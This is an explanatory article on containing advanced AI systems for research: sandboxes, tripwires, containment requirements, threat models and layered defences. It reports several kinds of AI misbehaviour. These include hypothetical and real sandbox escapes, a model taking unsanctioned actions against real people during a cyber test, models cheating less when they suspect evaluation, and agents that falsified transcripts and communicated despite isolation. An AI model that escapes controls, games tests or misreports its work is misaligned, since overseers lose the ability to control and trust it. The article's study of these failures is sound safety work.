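# Containing advanced AI systems for safe research, and when to do it

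## What does it mean to contain an AI?

In AI safety, containment means running an AI system so that it can affect the world only through channels its developers have chosen. A channel is any path by which information or influence passes in or out, such as the screen where a researcher reads the system's answers, a network cable, or a disk that two computers share. Researchers also call this boxing or confining an AI, and *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) treats the three terms as synonyms. People usually contain a system because they want to study it before they know what it can do or what it will try to do.

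The container consists of the hardware, software, procedures and staff that enforce the restriction. Staff are included because somebody always has the authority, or at least the practical ability, to let the system out. Researchers call this person the gatekeeper.

### The basic terms

Much of the older writing concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as a person. Present practice mostly concerns agents, which are AI systems that take actions, such as running code or sending a request to a website, to complete a task. An agent is built around a model, which consists of weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model responds to any input. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model.

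A developer can contain a model at any stage, including training, evaluation, internal use and release. During training, a computer adjusts the model's weights until the model performs well on material the developer has chosen. An evaluation tests what the model can do or tends to do. The developer's own staff often use a model before it is released to customers. This internal use is important for containment because it can begin while evaluations are still running.

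The most common building block of a container is the sandbox, an isolated computing environment for running untrusted code or an agent's actions. Code in a sandbox can reach only the files, network connections and other resources that someone has explicitly allowed. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), a sandboxed agent has a restricted view of the file system, limited network access and no passwords or keys unless someone grants them. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) points out that AI researchers also use the word more loosely, for simulators and supervised trials, and that the European Union's AI Act provides for "regulatory sandboxes", in which a company tests a system under an authority's supervision. A regulatory sandbox is a legal arrangement and may involve no technical barrier around the model.

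A virtual machine is a software imitation of a whole computer, with its own operating system, running inside a real one. It makes a strong sandbox because a program inside it interacts with the imitation and ordinarily has no access to the host. An air gap is a cruder measure that leaves the computer with no network connection to the outside. Babcock and colleagues consider an air gap insufficient by itself, since a system on a disconnected machine could still falsify its own test results or tamper with the hardware it runs on.

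A side channel is a path that carries information though nobody intended it to, such as the load one program places on a computer it shares with another. A tripwire is an automatic check that halts the system or alerts staff when it detects a sign of danger. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested tripwires for AGI. Babcock and colleagues add that tripwires help only if the container prevents the system from accessing them or the details of how they work.

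### Training, watching and guarding against theft

Containment limits what a model can do, whereas training changes what it tends to do, and containment should keep working when training fails. *How we contain Claude across products*, a May 2026 engineering post from Anthropic, illustrates the difference with figures on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model will read. On one benchmark, attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 model succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% of the time after a hundred attempts that adapted to the model's responses. That is good performance, but it does not justify giving the model access to something it must never touch. Containment also fails, but through bugs and wrong settings, which engineers can look for and fix.

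Watching an agent differs from containing it, because watching works only if a person or program recognises a bad action in time, whereas a boundary makes the action unavailable. Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, at first asked the user's permission before changing a file, running a command or using the network. Users approved about 93% of these requests, and they paid less attention the more of them they saw. Anthropic later built an automated reviewer, which catches roughly 83% of the actions in which the agent oversteps its task. When Anthropic put a sandbox around Claude Code, permission requests fell by 84%, because the agent could work freely inside it.

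In practice, containment and monitoring overlap. A tripwire, for example, is a form of monitoring built into the container. The two can also interfere with each other. Anthropic placed Cowork, its agent for office work, inside a virtual machine, and corporate customers then found that their own security software could not monitor activity inside it.

Protecting a model from theft means keeping outsiders from reaching its weights, while containment guards against the system the company is running. Some measures help with both. Limiting what can leave a network, for example, hinders both a thief and an agent. But a laboratory could secure its weights perfectly and still run an agent with open access to the internet. Containment also depends on securing the weights, because a thief with a copy can run the model outside any container.

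### From Lampson to the first practical designs

The problem of containment is older than the worry about intelligent machines. In computer security it goes back to *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973). Lampson observed that designers of protection systems mostly tried to stop unauthorised access to data. He asked instead how a customer who gives private data to someone else's program, which needs the data to do its job, can be sure that it will not pass the data on to the program's owner. The customer may notice wrong answers if the program does its job badly, but a leak will generally leave no sign.

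Lampson sorted possible leaks by the three kinds of path they could take. Some use storage that the program can write and an outsider can later read. Others use a legitimate output, such as the bill for the service, in which a program could encode a few bits of the customer's data. The rest use what Lampson named covert channels, which are paths nobody meant for communication, such as the program's effect on how fast the computer runs.

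A confined program could not leak anything if it were forbidden to call any other program. Lampson rejected this rule as impractical, because even routine requests to the operating system can carry information. He proposed instead that the customer must either trust or confine any program that the confined program calls. The customer also decides what may pass through the remaining legitimate and covert channels, or accepts some leakage and limits how much. Lampson thought this feasible, but conceded that there was "not likely to be any rigorous way of identifying every channel" in a system of even moderate complexity. His program was an ordinary one, and any bad intent belonged to the person who wrote it. The later literature addresses the same problem, but considers that the program itself may have bad intent.

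Eric Drexler, best known for his work on nanotechnology, had proposed holding superhuman machines under rules or physical confinement, so that people could examine their results and use them safely. Vernor Vinge (1993), a mathematician and science-fiction writer, replied in *The Coming Technological Singularity* that confinement is "intrinsically impractical". He asked the reader to imagine being locked in a house with a limited data link to keepers who think a million times more slowly. Over years of the prisoner's own time, he argued, they would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to lead to freedom. The thought experiment assumes a mind far faster than its keepers, with years of its own time to plan, so it is little guide to how long a container might hold a system at or below the human level. Much of the later disagreement depends on that difference.

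A common suggestion for containing an AI was to seal it in hardware with a single line to its programmers. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, used role-play to test whether someone playing the AI could persuade a gatekeeper to let it out. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers proposed that developers start AI systems off in simulated worlds, but he granted that a perfectly leakproof world would be useless to the people outside. In *Thinking inside the box*, Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined an "Oracle AI", which acts in the world only by answering questions, and found that even a system this limited was hard to control.

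Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, brought these ideas together. *Leakproofing the singularity* (Yampolskiy, 2011) defines the AI confinement problem and proposes a protocol for a more secure environment, which might delay harm while people benefit from the system. Researchers generally believed that nobody could maintain such confinement, though, according to *What to Do with the Singularity Paradox?* (Yampolskiy, 2012). In a later essay, *The AI containment problem*, Yampolskiy explicitly traces the problem to Lampson and again hopes only for a little more time to find a permanent solution.

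If the aim is delay, a container can be useful even though none lasts forever. In *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016) and in guidelines published the following year, James Babcock, János Kramár and Yampolskiy agreed that containment is no long-term solution. They described it as a tool for testing systems while developers are still trying to make them safe without it. Their new contribution was the engineering. They proposed building a prototype from several existing isolation tools, so that a flaw in one would not open the whole container, and checking that it worked with the software machine-learning researchers use. They distinguished light, medium and heavy containment, with the heavier grades more secure but harder to work with. They also warned that researchers might find the container so inconvenient that they disable part of it to get on with their work, a mundane danger that the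 philosophers had mostly overlooked.

### From one sealed machine to many agents

Nearly all of this writing described a single machine in a laboratory with a person reading its answers. As late as 2017, Babcock and colleagues wrote that they were mainly concerned with tests in which the system could be physically disconnected from the internet. That is reasonable for a system that only answers questions, because it needs only a way to receive the question and return the answer. Designers can debate how narrow to make each channel.

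Agents need much more access. They write files, run commands and call on outside services, and developers run them in large numbers at once. Claude Code works on the user's own computer, with access to files, commands and the network, and Anthropic says coding agents have limited usefulness without these. Programmers routinely install packages of other people's code from the internet, so an agent doing their work has to do the same. Agents' access has also grown quickly. In May 2026 Anthropic wrote that a year earlier it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down one of the company's internal services, and that such access had since become routine.

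The container has changed to suit. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes coding agents in the style of OpenAI's Codex that run each task in a separate cloud sandbox, with its own copy of the files, restrictions on the network and a quota of computing resources, so that one run cannot contaminate another. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for outside evaluators to inspect AI developers from within, lists what such an evaluator would look at:

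- how the developer decides which agents need a sandbox, and whether staff follow those criteria
- what can leave an agent's environment, and whether anyone would detect an escape
- which websites, tools, data and internal systems an agent can reach
- whether agents could obtain computing power that nobody granted them

Very few of the items on that list would have made sense for a sealed AI that only answers questions. An agent is contained largely by its permissions, which people revise as the work changes.

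Lampson's rule about trust fits this situation better than the image of the box. Under that rule, somebody must either trust or confine every outside service that a contained agent may call. Anthropic reached a similar view from experience and now treats each entry on a list of approved internet addresses as permission to use everything available at that address. Agents also make another of Lampson's conditions harder to meet. He assumed that a confined program must keep no memory between calls, but Anthropic reports that a growing share of an agent's information persists between sessions.

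The imagined motive for escape has also changed. Vinge's prisoner wanted to be free, whereas Anthropic has seen Claude models leave a sandbox "helpfully", to complete a task they had been given. A container for agents therefore has to hold even when the agent has no interest in escape for its own sake but the boundary blocks its task.

### Research containers and product limits

Companies use sandboxes and virtual machines both to study models and to sell them, and "containment" covers both uses. In research, the developer wants to find out what the model will do, including by giving it chances to do something harmful. Collab365's *Anthropic makes agent evaluations stop on sandbox escape*, a second-hand summary, reports that Anthropic responded to incidents in July 2026 by adopting sandboxes without internet access for its evaluations, with checks for escape routes before each run and a monitor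 that can end the run. In this setting, the developer can restrict the model severely as long as the restrictions do not spoil the test.

When a developer releases a product, it has already judged the model fit for sale, and the product has to be useful to customers. Containment then aims to limit what Anthropic calls the blast radius, the most damage a failure could do. On claude.ai, Claude runs code in a temporary environment on Anthropic's servers that lasts only for the session. Claude Code's sandbox lets the agent change files within the user's project and blocks network access by default. Cowork uses a virtual machine that exposes the folder the user selected and hides nearly everything else on the computer. Anthropic chose among these designs partly by considering whether users could recognize a dangerous command, which programmers usually can and office workers often cannot.

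Reliability also matters more in a product than in research. Cowork at first ran entirely inside its virtual machine, so it was unusable whenever the machine failed to start. Anthropic moved the part that directs the agent outside the machine and kept running code inside, judging that this weakened security only minimally. That may well be right for a model whose behaviour the company already knows, but researchers studying an unfamiliar model would have less reason to assume it.

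Keeping a model off the market does not contain it either. In April 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos Preview could cause too much harm to be released. Such a decision restricts customers' use of a model, but it doesn't determine what the model can access when the developer's own staff run it. The checks in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* cover agents that developers' staff run internally.

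## Why would safe research need containment first?

Developers find out what a new AI system can do mostly by testing it, and a test has to give the system some opportunity to act. If the system is dangerous, they may learn this only after handing it the opportunity. *The AGI Containment Problem* rests its case for containment on this difficulty. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Before testing, nobody knows what motives and abilities a new system has.
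2. Testing is the main way to find out.
3. A capable system may have reasons to pass the test regardless of its real properties, to influence how the test runs, or to escape from it.
4. The test that would show whether testing is safe may therefore be unsafe itself.
5. So developers need a protection that is in place before the first test and does not depend on the result.

Containment suits the last step because a boundary restricts a system regardless of its motives. An off switch is less suitable because a system that understands its situation could plan around someone cutting the power.

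### How strong are the premises?

The claim that developers don't know what their system can do is strongest when the system surprises them. *The AGI Containment Problem* suggests that the first AGI might come out of a design meant for a narrower range of tasks, in which case the experiment would run with the light precautions that suited the narrower system. Developers today usually know more about what to expect, because a new model tends to resemble the one before it and they can test partly trained versions.

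How much this helps depends on how fast abilities grow. If they grow gradually, Babcock and colleagues write, developers can learn about them by experiment as they appear. If they rise sharply after some critical point, for instance because the system has become good at improving itself, developers can learn little about this month's version from tests of last month's. Even gradual growth can surprise developers, because a system that overtakes people may be able to carry out plans that were useless to its weaker predecessors.

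The premise about motives is more speculative. It draws on AI researcher Steve Omohundro's argument that a system with almost any goal will find it useful to preserve itself, improve itself and acquire resources. This suggests that a system under test would want to pass, even if it lacked the property being tested for. It would also want to control the test environment, which offers information and leverage. If it guessed that an outside world existed, it would want to influence that too, perhaps by copying itself onto other computers. *The AGI Containment Problem* predicts this for a wide range of motivational systems, though not all.

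If Omohundro was wrong, the argument is somewhat less urgent, but the engineering is still useful. Babcock and colleagues point out that his thesis would still serve as a kind of upper bound on the difficulty. A container that can hold a system trying to escape should also hold one that isn't trying.

### The Super Mario example

A system can also cause problems without wanting freedom. *The AGI Containment Problem* describes a hypothetical AGI, about as capable as one of the smartest humans, that developers have trained to play Super Mario Brothers. Its only objective is a high score.

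The AGI starts by running and jumping like any other player. But to get the best possible score, it has to explore everything the game allows, including its bugs. Bugs that the programmers made by mistake are as much a part of the AGI's world as electricity is of ours. Human players have already used such bugs to skip levels, jump to the victory screen and run their own code inside the game. A player who can run code can set the score to 2³¹ − 1, which the paper gives as the largest number that fits in the game's score field.

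The AGI might be satisfied with that, but the software that reports its score may store the number in a larger format than the game does, which would allow a much higher score if the AGI could reach beyond the game. So the AGI looks for flaws in the surrounding software and finds some. It has now broken out of two restricted environments, and its score has risen by many orders of magnitude each time. It is running on an ordinary server, where it might discover humanity, the internet and many other games of Mario with scores lower than it wants.

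The paper leaves open whether what happens next is harmless. The example is useful because the AGI never departs from its objective. Nobody gave it a goal that concerned the outside world, and nothing marked the edge of the game as a line it should not cross. It learned during the test itself that crossing that line helped it meet its objective.

The game-playing AGI in this example would have to discover people and the internet, whereas a present-day language model has read about both before anyone tests it. A real incident now also illustrates the danger. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and that in nine of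 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations.

### Who tests the container?

The argument seems circular, because developers need a container before they can test a system safely, but how strong the container must be depends on abilities they have not tested yet.

Safe research would need containment first partly to provide a safety margin. *The AGI Containment Problem* requires a container to stay secure even if the AGI inside is significantly more intelligent than its developers anticipated. Containment would also come first because developers can test a container without putting an AGI in it. The paper proposes exercises in which a human security researcher takes the AGI's place and tries to get out. Engineers can also inspect the container piece by piece because they designed it, which nobody can yet do with the motives of a trained model.

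This avoids the circularity only to the extent that human experts are a fair stand-in for the system. They probably are for a model at or below their level. For a much more capable model, a developer would have to rely on the margin without a test showing that it is wide enough.

The circle also explains why the order matters. A developer who starts with a weak container and strengthens it after a bad result assumes that the bad result will be visible and survivable. Starting with a strong container and relaxing it later requires neither assumption. It is a greater burden, though, and developers can partly calculate how early to take it on.

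### Keeping the results trustworthy

People usually think of containment as protection for the outside world. *The AGI Containment Problem* adds a second purpose, which is to stop the system from tampering with its own tests. If a system can edit its logs or choose what a programmer sees when inspecting it, a reassuring result is no evidence that it is safe. Babcock and colleagues expect an unsafe AGI to have a motive for such tampering, since researchers who believe it is safe will give it more freedom.

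Containment can achieve one of these purposes without the other. An air gap may prevent harm during the test, but if the system forges its results, developers could trust those results and release it, and it could cause harm then.

Some tests need isolation to give valid results, even when the machine isn't dangerous. In 2017 the philosopher Susan Schneider and the astrophysicist Edwin Turner proposed a test for consciousness in machines. An examiner checks whether the machine readily grasps ideas that come easily to creatures with inner experience, such as a mind leaving its body or surviving death. A machine that had read what people write about these ideas could give convincing answers by imitation, so Schneider and Turner wanted developers to box the machine in and keep such material from it before the test. The test doesn't work for ordinary language models, because their training text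 is full of people describing their experience.

Babcock and colleagues see containment as a temporary tool. They name two properties that developers could work on using reliable tests. Value learning means programming a system to learn what humans value and to further those values. Corrigibility means programming it to help its creators find and fix its bugs, or at least not to resist them. They say that a system with both properties would not need containing, but that experience with software suggests developers are very unlikely to succeed at the first attempt, and containment is supposed to make a second attempt possible.

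### What if the system suspects a test?

Tests in a secure container may still give misleading results, because a model that recognises a test can behave well until it is over. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) distinguishes it from evaluation invariance, the extent to which a model behaves the same way whether or not it believes it is being tested. A model can be highly aware and still invariant, in which case its awareness does not make the results misleading.

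Awareness of being tested is now very common. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports on tests of unreleased models. In 96% of runs in one of those tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

That number counts only the runs in which the model raised the question, not how often it concluded that it was in a test or then acted differently. It would also help to know how often the model raises the same question during ordinary work. If it does so almost as often there, it tends to raise the question regardless of setting and is not especially good at telling tests from real use.

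An Anthropic measure that cheema describes comes closer to capturing behaviour. An investigator reviewed transcripts from automated audits using interpretability tools, which give a partial view of a model's internal state. A judge then scored each transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or more meant that the model's sense of being tested was connected to a concrete choice it made. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

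Cheema complains that Anthropic offered little or no estimate of how much suspicion changes a model's behavior, or in which direction. This is a serious gap, since a suspicious model might avoid a harmful action because it thinks somebody is watching, or take the action because it believes nothing around it is real.

A small experiment found the first kind of effect. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Adding the line cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but cut the older Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%.

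The same author, peralice, also ran Fable 5.2 on a wider set of such temptations. It cheated in only about 10% of runs, a third of the rate for the next most honest model. But it did cheat on an ordinary programming task with exploitable flaws. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the result holds up, a developer who looked only at the obvious tests would have greatly overestimated the model's honesty.

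So good behaviour in a container is weaker evidence than it looks, but the same isn't true of bad behaviour. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran AISI's test in simulation and found that the model frequently concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently went ahead in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said that real people would be harmed. Other companies' models gave similar results. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat undesired behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

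This finding gives another reason to contain a suspicious model. If a model acts recklessly because it believes its surroundings are fake, developers should make sure they are fake. Testing the model without containment would not remove its suspicion, and would expose real people to the consequences of its actions.

A container can ensure that developers have an accurate record of what the model did under test. To investigate whether the model would do the same elsewhere, they have to use other methods, such as comparing its behaviour across tests that are easier and harder for it to recognise.

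### Can a system learn human values in a box?

Value learning requires information about people, including what they want, what they regret and how they react when something goes wrong. But in their containment guidelines, Babcock and colleagues ask developers to identify information that should be kept from an AGI or that it could use to manipulate its keepers. Much of this is the same information, because knowing what people care about makes it easier both to help them and to deceive them.

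The conflict gets worse as systems become more capable. According to *The AGI Containment Problem*, an untrusted AGI past some level of intelligence shouldn't have two-way conversations, and at a higher level developers should handle even its log files with great care. Yet the most direct way for an AGI to learn what people value is to ask them and see how they respond.

One reply is that developers can still put a great deal inside a container, since it restricts only the channels to the outside. They can load a fixed library of human writing onto an isolated machine, and the system can study it without affecting anybody. Language models already acquire most of their knowledge of people from stored text. But the system cannot find out from a library when it has misunderstood. A person has to read its output and respond, which opens the channel that the strictest containment would close.

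Corrigibility may ease the problem, since a system can accept correction without fully understanding human values, but it does not remove the problem. Developers who want a system to learn from people will still have to accept some exposure, and they can reasonably accept more as evidence about the system accumulates. The right amount also depends on the purpose, because Schneider and Turner's test needs a machine that knows almost nothing about human experience, while value learning needs one that knows a lot.

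### Catching mistakes instead

A rival approach puts alignment first, which means trying to make a system pursue what its developers intend. Anthropic's 2025 essay *Putting up Bumpers* argues that a theory that guarantees success is unlikely to be ready in time, and proposes trial and error instead.

Developers would start with a model trained on a large body of text, then train it further to be helpful and honest. At several points they would audit it with many methods at once. If they found a warning sign, they would look for the cause, rewind the training as far as necessary and try again. Once the signs stopped appearing, they would deploy the model inside and outside the company and continue to monitor it.

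The plan assumes that the warning signs will stop after a fairly small number of rounds, and that a model that no longer shows them is very likely to be aligned. In an early, partly successful version of this loop, Anthropic found signs of cheating on programming tasks in partly trained versions of Claude 3.7 and reduced the problem by adjusting the training.

The bets could fail because each time developers retrain a model that failed an audit, they apply a little selection pressure in favour of models that pass without being safe. According to the essay, developers with half a dozen or more excellent and varied methods could plausibly repeat this loop thousands of times without much damage. With two or three methods and some bad luck, a handful of repetitions could let a dangerous model through. Containment is partly exposed to the same problem, since developers who retrained a model every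 time it set off a tripwire could end up with one that avoids tripwires.

Later evidence has weakened part of the essay's case. The essay argued that a model trying to slip past every audit would face immense obstacles, because it would have to tell real opportunities from artificial ones with little more silent reasoning than models could manage in 2025. Evaluation awareness has since made it easier for models to tell the two apart. On silent reasoning, 凤凰网 reports from AISI's findings that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any steps, has solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best among the models AISI had tested was about six minutes.

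In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, AISI's technical report on the same work, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that let monitors catch a model are weakening, some faster than the team had expected. Developers therefore cannot rely on the essay's confidence from 2025 without testing it again, although none of this evidence proves that a model could evade a full set of audits.

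The argument for containment also applies to this proposal. Every audit in the loop tests a model whose motives are still in question, and some models will fail. If a failure during an audit can cause harm, the audit needs to be contained. The essay calls for safeguards outside the model, but under its proposal developers would build them more selectively, in response to evidence about how aligned the model is. It contrasts this with AI control, a research programme that looks for safeguards strong enough to let people use a model safely even if it is thoroughly misaligned.

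Both positions accept that developers will make mistakes and have to correct them. Someone who puts containment first wants restrictions in place before the evidence arrives, while the essay proposes basing many of them on that evidence. The essay's approach is less burdensome and works well if early failures are small. But the essay claims confidence only for systems around the level of human experts, and it predicts that its main assumptions will start to fail once systems are substantially better than people at reasoning.

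Practice has moved towards containment first, at least for testing. Open internet access was standard in AISI's cyber tests before the 2026 incident, and AISI has since ended it. Anthropic, which published the bumpers proposal, has made a similar change.

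## What must a container guarantee?

*The AGI Containment Problem* starts from an idea in programming, the pure function. A pure function, such as a calculator's square-root key, always returns the same output for the same input and changes nothing else. Developers should be able to treat an AI system under test the same way, but a real system can depart from this ideal, for instance by reading a file nobody gave it or by leaving something behind for the next run. The paper sets out six requirements for a container, each of which prevents some of these departures.

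### The six requirements

A container should prevent unintended channels, so that developers know exactly what their system interacts with. Besides internet access, the paper mentions radio interference from the hardware, deleted files that remain on a disk, and information left over from an earlier test. An open channel can let the system cause harm outside the container, or let in something that spoils the test. *RecreationWorld* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers, asks an agent to rebuild a program from what it learns by using it. An agent that got hold of the program's source code could copy it instead. A failed isolation check therefore invalidates the whole run, because only lowering the score would suggest that the rest of the result was still meaningful.

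AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, published in August 2025, sorts isolation by what it restricts: the tools a model may use, its effect on the host computer, or its network access. A sandbox can restrict one of these tightly and another loosely, so knowing only that a model "ran in a sandbox" isn't very informative.

The next requirement is accurate logs. The system should have no direct control over the records of its own operation, and a programmer who inspects it during a run should see the computation that actually took place. Without accurate logs, developers cannot work out what went wrong after a bad result or trust a good one. With agents, a simpler mistake is to rely on the agent's own account of what it did. *AgentCanary* (2026), a framework for testing the security of agents, records changes in the test environment itself so that evaluators can check the agent's account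 against them. AISI keeps the software that runs a test outside the sandbox and sends commands in, though it acknowledges that agents may in future try to attack that software too.

Reliable checks, or tripwires, have to keep working when other parts fail. Otherwise, developers may learn about a problem only from its consequences. Singh and colleagues give the example of a robot with an emergency stop in its software. If the stop command has to wait in the same blocked queue as the robot's other commands, it is not an independent safeguard.

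Reproducibility means that developers can run the system again on the same inputs, perhaps with extra instruments attached, and get the same result. Any randomness should come from a recorded seed, the starting number from which a computer generates its "random" choices. Otherwise, developers may see worrying behaviour once and never be able to study it. Even knowing which model they tested can be difficult. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, requested one Claude model from a vendor and received an earlier version in 50 of 112 batches. In 36 of those batches, the only sign of the substitution was a field recorded with each call, so an evaluator who hadn't kept that field would have attributed the earlier version's behaviour to the requested model.

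After a test, a secure reset should return the hardware to its original state. If the reset fails, the next test begins on a contaminated machine. The system should never have access that would let it rewrite firmware, the low-level software built into devices such as disks, because changes there can survive when everything else is erased. Agents that keep notes between sessions raise a similar problem. Anthropic warns that malicious instructions saved in an agent's lasting memory will load again each time the agent starts. *AgentCanary* gives each test a fresh temporary environment. When a task runs over several sessions, it preserves the agent's state within that task and keeps it separate from other tasks.

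Finally, experiments that run at the same time or on the same hardware should not be able to communicate, because ten runs count as ten pieces of evidence only if they are separate. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated such a failure at OpenAI. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart communicated with one another, and that agents had falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated, always on a small scale.

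The slides for *The AGI Containment Problem* add that the computer must run only the code its developers want, and only where they want it. A computer running a coding agent can't meet the first requirement, because the agent's job is to write and run new code. Developers can still control where that code runs by keeping it inside the sandbox.

Singh and colleagues propose a weakest-link rule, under which a claim about a system can be no stronger than the weakest piece of evidence it depends on. Averaging a container's performance across these requirements would therefore be a mistake, because excellent isolation does not make up for logs that the system could have edited.

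### What an air gap leaves out

An air gap helps mainly with the requirement about channels, and meets it only partly. It removes the network connection but doesn't block radio signals, and *The AGI Containment Problem* warns that developers may create connections to get around technical problems. An air gap also doesn't keep the logs accurate or the hardware clean, and two experiments on the same disconnected machine can still influence each other. It may make reliable checks harder, since a tripwire that alerts staff elsewhere needs some path out of the machine.

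According to the slides, researchers will run AGI experiments on networked computers anyway, because they need the network for their work. They will probably compromise by configuring the network to limit where messages can come from and go to. Most agent testing now works roughly like this.

A container can also meet every technical requirement and still permit harm through a channel that its developers opened on purpose. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) stresses that no agent in its cyber tests broke out of the sandbox or attacked AISI's own systems. The agents acted on real people through internet access that AISI had given them to download tools. A container enforces limits on what the system may reach, but developers have to choose those limits. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (1 October 2026) reported that the institute had tightened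 its controls on internet access, started monitoring tests as they run and reassessed how it designs them.

### What should the container be able to withstand?

How strong each protection must be depends on the threat model, a description of what might attack the container, what it would want and what it could do. Babcock and colleagues take Omohundro's self-preserving, resource-seeking system as the worst case for motives. They borrow their list of abilities from Bostrom: amplifying its own intelligence, strategic planning, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity.

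How a system might escape depends on its abilities. A system good at planning and hacking might exploit flaws in the software. One skilled at technology research might find side channels that nobody had thought of. A socially skilled system might talk somebody into opening the container, and other abilities might give it something to offer that person or threaten them with.

A list like this is useful because a system's abilities can be very uneven. Babcock and colleagues mention the chess computer Deep Blue, which played chess at a superhuman level but was worse than people at tic-tac-toe. If a model is far better at programming than at persuasion, its developers probably need stronger technical barriers before they need strict limits on conversation. Evaluating each ability separately can therefore help them decide which protections to strengthen.

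Anthropic sorts the threats to its products by source. Users may misuse an agent, the model may misbehave by itself, or outsiders may attack through material the agent reads. The 2017 threat model focuses on a system that tries to escape and mentions outsiders mainly as possible spies. It barely addresses an agent that follows instructions planted by an attacker. Such an agent can do damage without leaving its container. For example, a compromised Claude in Cowork could damage the files in the folder the user had selected.

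In August 2025 AISI's primary concern was that agents would damage infrastructure unintentionally, though it was also researching defences against models that might attack their sandboxes. A container designed to limit accidents can be much simpler than one designed to withstand a determined attacker, but developers who choose the simpler design are relying on a judgement that the model will not deliberately attack it.

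### Soundness, breadth and usability

Babcock and colleagues propose three criteria for judging a container's design. The first is soundness, meaning that enough independent review could eventually make people confident that the container is secure. A sound design may still have bugs, as long as fixing them would make it secure. The designers' own confidence is weak evidence of security, because anyone can build a system that they don't know how to break.

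Breadth means covering all reasonable scenarios. In 2017 nobody knew whether a company or a university would build the first AGI, how large its team would be, or what algorithms it would use. Usability means the container works with researchers' normal tools and is not too tedious to set up, so they have little reason to disable part of it.

Machine learning brings these criteria into conflict. Babcock and colleagues expected AGI to run on many connected computers, which existing sandboxing tools weren't designed for. AI work also depends on graphics processors, whose drivers are complicated and need deep access to the hardware. A container without graphics processors would be easier to secure, but almost nobody building advanced AI could use it. Designers therefore have to include parts they can't fully trust. Even the established tools had critical flaws, discovered within the previous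 two years, in every major sandbox and virtual-machine product that Babcock and colleagues examined.

### How much do extra layers help?

If any component may have undiscovered flaws, the container should be able to survive the failure of some components. Defence in depth layers several protections so that one failure does not open the container. *The AGI Containment Problem* sketches a design in which a system has to break an inner layer before it can attack the next. The idea is now standard in the industry. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes the company's approach from research to public release as defence in depth.

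Some invented numbers illustrate the attraction. Suppose a container has three independent layers, each of which fails in 1 test out of 20. The probability that all three fail together is:

1/20 × 1/20 × 1/20 = 1/8,000

Now suppose that all three layers depend on one shared component, such as a single administrator's account. It fails in 1 test out of 50 and defeats all three layers when it does. The total probability of failure is then:

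1/50 + (49/50 × 1/8,000) ≈ 0.0201

The total chance of failure is about 1 in 50, so the shared component has cancelled nearly all the benefit of layering. Making every layer five times as reliable would barely change the total. If the shared component failed only 1 time in 1,000, the total would fall to about 1 in 890.

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) does a similar calculation for alignment methods. If ten independent methods each fail 10% of the time, all ten will fail together once in ten billion cases. If exactly the same conditions defeat all of them, they will fail together 10% of the time, and a single method that fails 1% of the time would be better.

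Real protections usually fall between these extremes. Yang tested checkers that decide whether an agent's proposed action may go ahead, using 560 actions that they should have blocked. Two AI checkers each missed 10.5% of these actions. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed about 1.1% of the actions, but both missed 5.2%. A set of fixed rules missed 13.4% by itself. The rules and one of the AI checkers both missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent.

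AI checkers may miss the same actions partly because some actions are hard for any reader to judge. Yang estimates that this explains about 32% to 62% of the overlap in what they miss, depending on the method, and the cause of the rest is unclear.

Yang also found that a checker's accuracy when used alone poorly predicted how much it helped when combined with other checkers. An expanded set of rules missed a fifth fewer dangerous actions than the original set, but the AI checkers would have stopped all the newly caught actions anyway. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 86% of the dangerous actions when used alone, yet it caught a few that groups of three AI checkers had let through.

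These results come from prepared examples, and nobody adapted the actions to get past the checkers. An attacker who knew the rules could avoid them. Even without an attacker, the rules missed 52.9% of dangerous actions in a set of examples from areas they weren't designed for. The experiment gives good reason to combine different kinds of protection, but its figures don't measure how often a container would fail under attack.

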